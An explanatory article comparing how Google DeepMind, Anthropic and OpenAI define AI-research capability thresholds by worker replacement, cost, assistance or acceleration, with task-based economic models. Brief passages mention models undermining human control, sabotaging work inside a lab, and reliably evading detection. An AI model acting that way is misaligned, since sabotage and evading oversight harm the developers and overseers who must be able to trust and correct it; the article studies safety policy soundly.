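# Defining an AI capability level by whether AI can replace workers at comparable cost

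## What a capability level is, and one defined by replacing workers

A frontier safety policy states which capabilities an AI developer treats as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have since made the same promise. Twelve had written one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

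The core of these policies is a list of capability levels. A capability level is an ability that the developer describes in advance and that calls for stated protections once a model has it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) defines each "critical capability level" as the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks, for instance, if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

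Most of the levels in that document concern weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Two concern AI research, and one of them refers to Google's own employees. Roughly, a model reaches that level when AI could do all the work of the company's AI researchers for about what they cost. A capability level of this kind is a replacement definition, and the workers it compares the AI to are its reference workers. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written thresholds for AI research, but in other terms.

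### Why a laboratory fixes the trigger beforehand

Protections take time to build. A company cannot harden its data centres within a week of learning that its model is worth stealing. If a laboratory waits until it has the model to decide what counts as dangerous, it will make that decision under pressure from a launch date and competitors.

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and each time their "effective compute" grew sixfold. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and better algorithms. Staff were to design the tests so that a model would pass them a full interval before it reached the capability level, leaving that time to prepare. If a model passed before the protections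 were ready, the company would hold back further deployment or development, or add safeguards such as more precise tests.

Under the looser version 3.1, Google DeepMind now assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have become materially more capable. It uses "alert thresholds", which may be based on test results, expert opinion or other information, to detect when a model could reach a level before the next assessment. The company still sets in advance the level that triggers a response, but it may now wait until a model reaches that level to choose the specific protections, because it says it cannot always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier.

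There are two ways to write such a trigger. One is to set a score on a task benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A laboratory might, hypothetically, declare that its protections begin when a model solves 80 per cent of some set of machine learning problems. Anyone who has the tasks can repeat the test. But the score is not itself the danger, so somebody has to argue that a model at 80 per cent is dangerous and a model at 70 per cent is not, and that argument may not hold up over time.

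The alternative is to define the level by whether AI can replace workers at comparable cost. This definition is much more closely tied to the feared outcome, because if AI can do everything that AI researchers do, at a price that makes it worth using, then it can build better AI. But the level is harder to measure, since a company can't learn from a short test whether it could do without a team. Google DeepMind defines its level in economic terms and treats test results as evidence, along with what it knows about how much AI has sped up its own research.

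### The automation level and the reason for it

Google DeepMind calls the level "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML R&D is machine learning research and development). Its full definition is that a model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is "focused on improving AI capabilities", "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The glossary it added in April 2026 has no entry for "automate", "team" or "costs".

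Google DeepMind's stated reason is that someone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond those in its other levels. This "could be catastrophic" if there is no effective defence against rapidly improving and perhaps superhuman systems in hostile hands. The argument helps explain why the level is defined by comparison with workers. A thief who copies a model today does not also get the people who built it, but a model past this level could in effect do their work, so the thief would need only the computers to run it on. When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) made the broader point that the uncontrolled spread of such capabilities could make it hard for society to manage AI development and adapt to its pace.

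The company's 2024 text used a more mathematical phrase, "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". If a capability C grows in proportion to its own size, dC/dt = kC, it doubles at regular intervals. If better AI also speeds up the research that improves it, growth might instead follow dC/dt = kC², which gives C(t) = C₀/(1 − kC₀t), where C₀ is the starting capability. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and C becomes infinite at time 1/(kC₀). No real process does that, since computing power or something else would run short first, but the equation illustrates the kind of accelerating growth that causes concern. The company dropped the phrase from later wordings of the level.

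The reasons have also widened. In 2024 they concerned only misuse and proliferation. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) added that models able to speed up AI research may be better at undermining human control, and that their usefulness may tempt developers to deploy them more widely, at higher risk. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, linked this to the likelihood that developers will build such models into their process for making and deploying AI.

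### The definition, clause by clause

The word "can" makes this a claim about ability, so a model that could replace the team has reached the level even if Google never lets it do so. The ability is also not that of the model alone, because Google's testers try to equip it as a serious user would, with ample computing power and with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

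"Fully automate" most naturally means that AI does every task in the job and the output no longer depends on any human's work. If a team of ten hands over its coding, experiments and reports to AI until only one person remains, who decides which results to believe, the model is still short of the level. Google's own findings of October 2026 also describe automation short of the level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about one of its models, reports that some components of AI research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

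The company's reference worker is a "team of researchers at Google", which is a group from a single employer. A group is harder to replace than a person, since its members also divide up work, catch one another's mistakes and choose what to do next. The phrase "focused on improving AI capabilities" limits which researchers count. A model that could replace only Google's quantum physicists would not qualify, and on a literal reading, neither would one that could replace only its AI safety researchers. Chip designers are a hard case because better chips do make AI more capable.

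The cost clause excludes a model that can do the work only at a far higher cost than the workers. All-inclusive cost is everything spent to get acceptable work done, including failed attempts, checking and overheads as well as wages or computing. Suppose a team's all-inclusive cost is 10 million dollars a year. A model that does the same work for 11 million presumably meets the condition, and one that costs 100 million does not. It is unclear whether a model that costs 20 million qualifies, because Google DeepMind has not given a figure for "approximately". Taken literally, "comparable" would also exclude a model that did the work for 1 million, which cannot be the intention.

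### Some team, or every team?

The largest ambiguity in the definition is the word "any", which could mean that the model must be able to automate the work of *some* team or of *every* team. The threshold is the ability needed to replace the easiest team to automate on the first reading, and the hardest on the second. These thresholds could be far apart, because a model might be able to replace a team that filters training data by well-understood methods long before it could replace one that looks for new model designs with few experiments and a great deal of judgement.

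English usage doesn't settle whether "any" means every one or at least one. "She can beat any player in the club" means that she can beat all of them. "If she can beat any player in the club, she may join" more readily means that one win is enough. Google's definition has the form of the first sentence, but a safety policy uses it as a condition, as in the second, so that certain protections apply if a model can automate the work of any team.

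The "every" reading fits the rest of the policy better. A thief who stole AI that could replace only one data-filtering team would not soon overtake everyone else, so the stated reason for the level would hardly apply. The 2024 and February 2025 versions required AI to automate the entire "AI R&D pipeline". Flynn and colleagues said the September 2025 revision sharpened the definitions to identify the critical threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. Lowering the requirement from the whole pipeline to one easily replaced team would be an odd way to do that. The other reading has some support, because a level meant to give people time to respond should be reached early, and AI that could replace even one team would be a clear warning. Google DeepMind's text does not settle which reading is correct.

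Even with the word "every", the definition leaves open whether a model must be able to replace all the teams at once. A model might be able to replace any one team while people in the other teams use and correct its output, and still fail if all the teams left together. The old wording about a pipeline covered that case, but the wording about teams does not clearly cover it.

### What follows when a model reaches the level

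The most expensive consequence is protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 4" for the weights, on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. At that level a developer may, for example, isolate the weights, strengthen data centre security and reduce the number of points open to attack.

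Google DeepMind only recommends this level of security, which it says may carry "substantial innovation costs". It stresses that the whole field must adopt the level, and that society gains little if one company does so alone. The company may also accept less if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it concludes that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

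The level also calls for a safety case, an argument set out so that others can assess it, that the developer has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body inside Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model to outsiders. It must also do so before "high-risk internal deployments", in which Google's employees use the model for things that could enable a severe threat, such as automating AI research. Reviewing internal use makes sense because a model that can do research may do its most consequential work before any customer sees it. In September 2025 the review covered "large scale" internal use, so the criterion has since changed from the size of the use to its kind. The condition on security applies to further development of the model, but the review does not.

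The company makes all these decisions internally. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* largely welcomed the 2026 revision but objected that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The objection is somewhat persuasive because this definition needs so much interpretation.

### The lower level, and how the wording on cost changed

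Alongside the automation level, Google defines "ML R&D acceleration level 1". A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.

At this level, people have already used the model to develop AI, and progress has become much faster. The level is defined by this acceleration, which is the pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier reference period. The definition doesn't involve workers or prices.

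Neither level implies the other. AI tools could double the pace of research without any team losing staff, and a model able to replace every team would not speed up research if nobody used it. The company recommends only security level 3 for the acceleration level. It expects the speed-up to come from models built into a laboratory's workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit.

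Both levels have changed since 2024. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) came between the original wording and the current one.

| Version | What AI must automate | At what cost | The lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | the AI R&D pipeline | "at a fraction of human labor costs" | could significantly accelerate AI research, e.g. algorithmic progress by 3X |
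| 2.0, February 2025 | the AI R&D pipeline | "at a competitive cost", relative to humans with AI tools | can accelerate or has accelerated AI progress substantially, e.g. to twice its 2020–2024 rates |
| 3.0, September 2025 | the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | has accelerated AI progress substantially from historical rates |
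| 3.1, April 2026 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The price part of the condition has become easier for a model to meet. Suppose again that a team costs 10 million dollars and a model does its work for 9 million. The model qualifies under the September 2025 wording but not under the May 2024 wording, because nine tenths is not "a fraction" in the intended sense. The model's cost would have to fall to perhaps 2 or 3 million. If AI gets cheaper to run over time, models will meet the newer wording sooner.

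The human side of the comparison also changed. The 2024 wording was "labor costs", which suggests pay, while "all-inclusive" adds the other expenses of a research team. In February 2025 Google DeepMind specified that the humans in the comparison work with AI tools. This sets a higher bar for full automation, since people with good tools get more done for the same money. The company dropped that sentence seven months later and did not restore it in April 2026. The comparison presumably includes whatever tools a present-day Google team uses, but the definition no longer makes this explicit.

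## Other definitions that name a worker, a speed or a sum of money

Researchers compared AI with paid workers long before any company wrote a frontier safety policy. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Nilsson also suggested tracking progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His test ignores cost, so a machine that did an accountant's work at fifty times an accountant's salary would still count.

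Surveys of AI researchers added cost to the definition. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues (2017) asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked others about occupations instead of tasks. In the 2023 round of the survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116, even though an occupation consists of tasks. The respondents may have seen a real difference between tasks and occupations, or the wording alone may have produced the 69-year gap. Either explanation is a reason not to treat economic definitions as interchangeable.

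OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify how to measure "most". If a system outperformed people in only the lowest-paid 60 per cent of occupations, those occupations might account for well under half of all wages. The Charter does not specify a price either. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A typical condition for doing so would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

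Later definitions mostly narrow the comparison from the whole economy to AI research. They variously measure replacement (whether AI can do a worker's whole job), assistance (how much more people get done with AI's help), acceleration (how fast AI improves compared with some earlier period) and revenue (how much money AI brings in).

### From one junior researcher to the whole research staff

Anthropic used to have a replacement definition based on one junior employee instead of a Google team. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reached the level "AI R&D-4" if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". "Remote-only" limits the job to what a person can do through a computer, which is also how a model works. "Entry-level" is harder to apply because a junior researcher who does well gets harder assignments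 within months, and Anthropic did not specify whether a model had to do those too or only the work of her first weeks.

The level had no cost clause, so a model that needed $5 million of computing a year to do one junior researcher's job would have reached it. There is a case for leaving cost out. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger at this level came mainly from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, and generally did not depend on theft of the weights. An expensive model can commit sabotage too. But a company is unlikely to give much of its work to a model that costs many times what its staff do, so price still affects how many chances for sabotage the model gets.

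Anthropic removed this level in February 2026 and had no replacement definition for about five weeks. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* brought one back with a different reference worker. To meet it, Anthropic's models had to be able to replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive costs, which Anthropic defined as "within a factor of 5".

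Anthropic's phrase "entire set" avoids the ambiguity in Google DeepMind's "any team", and its factor of 5 sets a numerical limit on cost, which Google DeepMind does not give. Suppose Anthropic's research staff costs 1 billion dollars a year. Models that did all of the staff's work for 4 billion would meet Anthropic's condition but would probably be too expensive to count as "approximately comparable" in cost under Google DeepMind's. Anthropic is therefore more lenient about price and, unless Google DeepMind also means every team at once, stricter about how much of the workforce AI must replace. Anthropic's plural "models" also allows several systems to share the work.

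*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues about how AI might develop over a few years, includes a narrower replacement definition as one of its milestones, the "superhuman coder". A company has one if it could use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. For a company with 200 engineers, that means 6,000 agents with the combined coding speed of 180,000 copies of its best engineer. Because the definition sets the number of agents, their speed and their share of computing power, it excludes a brilliant but slow system and a fast one that needs half the company's computing power.

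The superhuman coder replaces only part of a job. It writes and debugs the code for experiments, while people may still choose which experiments to run. Its cost limit is also unusual because it depends on the company's computing budget instead of wages. If the company spends 10 billion dollars a year on computing, the agents may use up to 500 million dollars' worth.

Cost clauses are also useful outside AI research. METR's template for a frontier safety policy has one in its level for cyberattacks. Cost matters there for a similar reason. A model that can break into a network but costs more to run than a team of skilled hackers adds little to what a rich attacker can already do.

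### An assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI research, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI measures that impact against what the same researchers could do in 2024.

This definition names a worker, but AI does not have to replace anyone to meet it. The mid-career engineer is a unit for measuring uplift, the gain in a person's output or speed from using AI. Suppose a researcher would have needed ten weeks for a project in 2024, or six with a good engineer's help. If using a model lets her finish in six weeks, the model has had the required effect on that project. It may have taken over a third of the engineering or saved her twenty minutes at a time across all her work, and she may have checked every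 line of its code. Those differences matter under a definition based on replacement, but not under one based on assistance.

OpenAI's researchers already used AI tools in 2024, the year chosen for comparison, so the model has to supply an engineer's worth of help beyond what those tools gave. The word "every" is ambiguous, because an engineer would help someone who runs large experiments far more than someone who mostly thinks about theory. The same model could therefore meet the definition for one researcher and fail it for another. OpenAI probably means that the effect across the whole staff should be as large as if it had hired all those engineers, but it gives no figure for that effect, in hours or in output.

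OpenAI's High level has no cost limit, so an assistant that cost three times an engineer's salary would still qualify. OpenAI describes High as a sign that AI self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical would require. At High, OpenAI requires security controls that meet a stated standard.

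### How much faster AI is improving

Anthropic's version 2.2 also had an acceleration level above the junior researcher level. This level, "AI R&D-5", was reached if Anthropic observed or projected a year of progress equal to two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

Anthropic estimated that effective compute grows about 35 times in a normal year. This is the product of three factors: the computing power used for training had grown about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms were worth a further 2.8 times, and improvements made after the main training run were worth an informally estimated 3 times. Doubling the pace fits two normal years of growth into one, which squares the yearly factor rather than doubling it. Effective compute would then grow 35² = 1,225 times in a single year, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

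Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the idea but worded it more plainly. A model would cross the threshold if it could fit two years' worth of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that this meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not doubling the productivity of its researchers, as some readers had thought. Doubling the rate of progress is harder, because research also depends on things other than researchers. If a laboratory's staff produce twice as many ideas but have the same number of chips to test them on, progress will be less than twice as fast.

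Anthropic used the years 2018 to 2024 as the baseline only until April. Version 3.1 compares the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Version 3.4 adds a second comparison, with the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Progress must be twice as fast as both paces.

Suppose the fastest earlier progress was a factor of 9 a year, a chip shortage would now cut that to 5, and AI researchers raise it to 25. Doubling the pace means squaring the yearly factor. Since 25 is 5², AI has doubled the pace that would otherwise have occurred, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1. Version 3.4 requires twice the fastest earlier pace, which would be 9², or a factor of 81 a year, so this progress falls far short.

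Anthropic's definition sets two conditions besides speed. It must be plausible that automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. The trend, if it continues, must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. These conditions bring the definition closer to the feared process, in which AI improves AI. They also require judgements about causes and the future, whereas speed alone might have been measured.

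A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for recursive self-improvement in two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". This is in effect a replacement definition with a very high bar, though OpenAI does not say what such an agent must be able to do. The second, a lagging indicator, is to cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must be sustainable for several months, so one lucky breakthrough does not count.

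OpenAI's threshold of a fifth of the time means five times the normal pace, while Anthropic's is twice the pace. The difference is large because gains compound. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at twice the pace brings an 81-fold gain, and a year at five times the pace brings a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. This comparison is rough, since OpenAI counts the weeks between model generations, and some generations may improve more than others. Still, a laboratory could go well past Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's.

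The companies also plan different responses. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plan at its threshold does not include an automatic halt, but it does include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development activity and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

### A definition in dollars

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed to define AGI by profit. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology at that point.

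In a contract, a sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", because accountants can verify profits without a theory of intelligence. The reported wording loses some of that advantage because it refers to profits that the systems *could* generate, which accounts don't record.

Profit is a poor measure of what AI can do, because it depends on customers, competitors and the price of chips at least as much as on ability. A company could earn 100 billion dollars from a popular chatbot with advertisements without replacing any researchers. Or its systems might be able to replace all its researchers, but competition from equally good rivals could push prices down to cost and leave almost no profit. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

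### Wording, baselines and judges

The table lists the main definitions. "Full" means that AI must do all of the work a definition covers, and "partial" means that people may still do some of it.

| Definition | Kind | Reference worker | Full or partial | Cost clause | Baseline year | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test, 2005 | replacement | people in ordinary paid jobs | full, scored by share of jobs | none | none | nobody named |
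| Expert surveys, from 2016 | replacement | all human workers | full | "more cheaply" | none | nobody; respondents forecast a date |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | replacement | humans in general | partial ("most" work) | none | none | OpenAI |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract, reported 2024 | revenue | none | does not apply | none; about $100 billion in profit | none | OpenAI, with an expert panel from October 2025 |
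| Anthropic, AI R&D-4, 2025 | replacement | one entry-level, remote-only researcher | full | none | none | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | acceleration | none | does not apply | none | 2018–2024 | the same two people |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, first route | replacement | all its research scientists and engineers | full | within a factor of 5 | none | the same two people |
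| Anthropic, version 3.4, second route | acceleration | none | does not apply | none | no fixed year; pace without significant AI help | the same two people |
| OpenAI, High, 2025 | assistance | a mid-career research engineer as assistant | partial | none | 2024 | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI, Critical, 2025 | acceleration, or a superhuman agent | a research scientist, for the agent | full | none | 2024, for the speed | OpenAI's leadership |
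| Superhuman coder, *AI 2027* | replacement | the company's best engineer | partial (coding only) | 5 per cent of computing power | none | nobody named |

Explicit cost limits are rare. Among the laboratories' own definitions here, only Anthropic's current replacement route has one. OpenAI prefers a fixed year, which has the advantage of staying the same while the company's staff and tools change.

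At both companies, insiders make the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgment on its risk assessments. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Anthropic does require an outside review if its models cross the research threshold and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information.

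Outsiders can already disagree in public. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and other unpublished data. METR, whose opinion does not bind Anthropic, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

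Several of the definitions in the table are no longer in force. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, effective since 8 July, as its current policy. The junior researcher and the 2018–2024 baseline therefore no longer apply, although they still appear in discussions of Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI's position is less settled. The wording of High and Critical dates from April 2025. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that level.

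OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. Its middle tier for loss of control covers models that can reliably evade detection and whose impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" doing complex, sustained tasks. That tier has a reference worker of sorts, but no price or baseline year. OpenAI intends to use the two frameworks side by side.

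### Meeting one definition and missing another

A laboratory whose AI could do everything a new junior researcher does, at ten times her cost, would have reached Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold. It would not qualify under the current replacement route, both because the AI costs too much and because the laboratory still could not do without its senior staff.

Suppose another laboratory gives its researchers superb coding tools, and nobody loses a job. Each researcher gets as much done as if she had an engineer to help her, but they all have to wait for the same chips, so AI progress speeds up by only a fifth. That satisfies the wording of OpenAI's High level but falls far short of either company's acceleration threshold.

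Replacement without acceleration is possible too. If a laboratory replaced its entire research staff with AI that was equally good, equally fast and three times as expensive, the AI would immediately meet Anthropic's replacement route, but progress would continue at the old pace. In practice, the laboratory could probably run more copies of the AI than it had employees, and progress would then speed up, but only as far as its budget and chip supply allowed.

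The reverse case, acceleration without replacement, occurred in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company reported that the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. In a filing for its stock market flotation on 10 November, it announced that it had still met its threshold for automated research, through the acceleration route.

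The two statements are compatible because one concerns whether a particular model can replace workers, and the other concerns how much a company's research as a whole speeds up over many months and several models. Anthropic's wording also covers a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. The company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have seen the doubling in its existing models. Zinner pointed out that the filing does not specify which future models, how much acceleration, or when. If the pace does no more than double, it would be far below the fivefold speed-up at which OpenAI would stop development.

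## When a worker counts as replaced: jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which machines take over a few at a time. On that view, AI can do most of a team's work long before Anthropic can do without the team. It can also speed up research, as Anthropic expects, before that point.

### The cost rule for a single task

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used this idea to explain how computers had changed American jobs. They described work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and asked which ones a computer could do. Computers replaced people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and made people more productive at the others. A machine could take over much of a job without doing everything the worker did. Cash machines did much of a bank teller's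 work, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

Automation takes tasks away from people. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, added that the economy also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, and these bring work back.

In models of this kind each task goes to whoever does it more cheaply. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the rule in a form that is easy to apply. Let r be the price of an hour of the machine and w the price of an hour of labour, and let ψₖ and ψₗ be the amounts of task i that each completes in that hour. A firm automates the task when

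r/ψₖ < w/ψₗ

so what matters is the cost of a finished piece of work. Suppose a researcher costs 100 dollars an hour and can check five experiment logs in that time, or 20 dollars a log. An AI system that costs 6 dollars an hour and checks only two logs does each one for 3 dollars, so it gets the task despite being slower. Choosing the next experiment might take the researcher two hours, or 200 dollars. If the AI needs 5,000 dollars of computing to choose equally well, the researcher keeps that task.

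If a machine improves gradually, a firm following this rule switches to it when it costs the same as the worker, which is the point that "comparable cost" definitions describe. The switch saves nothing at first, and the gain comes later. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the American industries they studied, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. A laboratory that switches to AI as soon as it matches its researchers on cost therefore saves no money at first, but its research is then done by something that may improve much faster than people do.

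### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a job costs a company 100,000 dollars a year and consists of ten tasks that cost 10,000 dollars each. AI can now do nine of them for 1,000 dollars each but cannot do the last one. The company now pays 9,000 dollars for AI and 10,000 for the worker's remaining task, which together come to 19 per cent of the original cost.

The AI in this example does nine of the job's ten tasks, but it still doesn't meet a replacement definition. Its cost is far below any limit that Google DeepMind or Anthropic might set, but the output depends on a person, so the job is not fully automated. The company might still cut many jobs. If ten people did this work and the company wants no more of it than before, one of them can now do the tenth task for everyone, and the company can cut the other nine jobs. If it wants ten times as much work, it keeps all ten people. The AI is equally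 capable in both cases, so the number of people a laboratory employs is poor evidence of whether its AI has reached the level.

Economists often rate jobs by "exposure", roughly the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. This job would score 90 per cent. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that such measures do not show whether a firm will adopt AI or a worker will lose a job.

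Now suppose the AI can also do the tenth task, but only for 91,000 dollars. The whole job then costs 100,000 dollars, exactly what the worker used to cost. If the cost clause applies to the work as a whole, which is the natural reading, the AI now meets Google DeepMind's condition, even though it is nine times as expensive as a person at the tenth task. Anthropic's factor of 5 would allow that task to cost up to 491,000 dollars. In either case, it would be cheaper to keep the worker on the tenth task for 10,000 dollars. A model can therefore reach the level while the cheapest arrangement still includes people. Cheap AI on the easy tasks makes this more likely, because it leaves more of the budget for the hard one.

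The effect on speed is different. Suppose a project consists of the same ten tasks, each takes a week, and each must wait for the one before. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project takes one week instead of ten. No improvement in those nine tasks can take the speed-up past tenfold. If the AI is merely ten times as fast as a person, the nine tasks take 0.9 weeks and the project 1.9, a speed-up of about 5.3. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the speed-up is

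1/(1 − p + p/s)

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

By this formula, a project goes twice as fast once very fast AI does half the work, and five times as fast once it does four fifths. The acceleration thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But by the same reasoning, a laboratory could expect a doubling while its researchers still do much of the work.

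### How much one missing task holds back the others

The tenth task is a bottleneck task, because the other nine cannot make up for its absence. How tightly it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. This number measures how far people shift from one input to another when relative prices change. For machines (K) and labour (L), with prices r and w, it is

σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(w/r)

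If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machinery per worker, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

The same number can describe how tasks combine. Jones and Tonetti use a standard formula for total output Y, made from the quantities Yᵢ of the separate tasks:

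Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative. If AI supplies an unlimited amount of nine tasks, their terms in the sum shrink to zero and output equals the quantity of the tenth. If every task starts at one unit, output therefore rises from 10^(σ/(σ−1)) to 1, which is growth by a factor of 10^(σ/(1−σ)).

In this hypothetical example, ten people each do one task, and AI can do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts for free. The table shows how much output grows, first if the other nine people cannot do the tenth task, and then if they can all move to it and do it equally well.

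| Elasticity between tasks | Nobody can switch | All ten do the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for American industry, partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, and in their model σ must be lower still. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously and its price collapsed. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. None of this evidence comes from AI laboratories, where tasks may combine differently.

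Jones and Tonetti estimate that, because of weak links, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. The figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms automated each year, a step they call "heroic". It still helps to separate progress that makes AI cheaper from progress that lets it do new tasks. In the ten-task job, halving the price of the AI lowers the total cost from 19,000 dollars to 14,500, but only a new ability brings replacement closer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research, with one number for how fast better technology makes AI cheaper at the tasks it can do and another for how fast it shrinks the share that only people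 can do.

Low quality in one task can also create a bottleneck. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a project needs ten tasks and each goes right 99 per cent of the time, the project succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If one of those tasks goes right only half the time, the success rate falls to about 46 per cent. A research team would have this problem if its AI wrote flawless code but misjudged which results to believe half the time.

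Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this theory to AI. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, she spends longer on the rest and does them better, which raises the value of the whole product. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating another, so a firm can't apply the cost rule to each task separately. It may automate nothing for years while AI steadily improves, then automate several tasks at once. They conclude that exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way.

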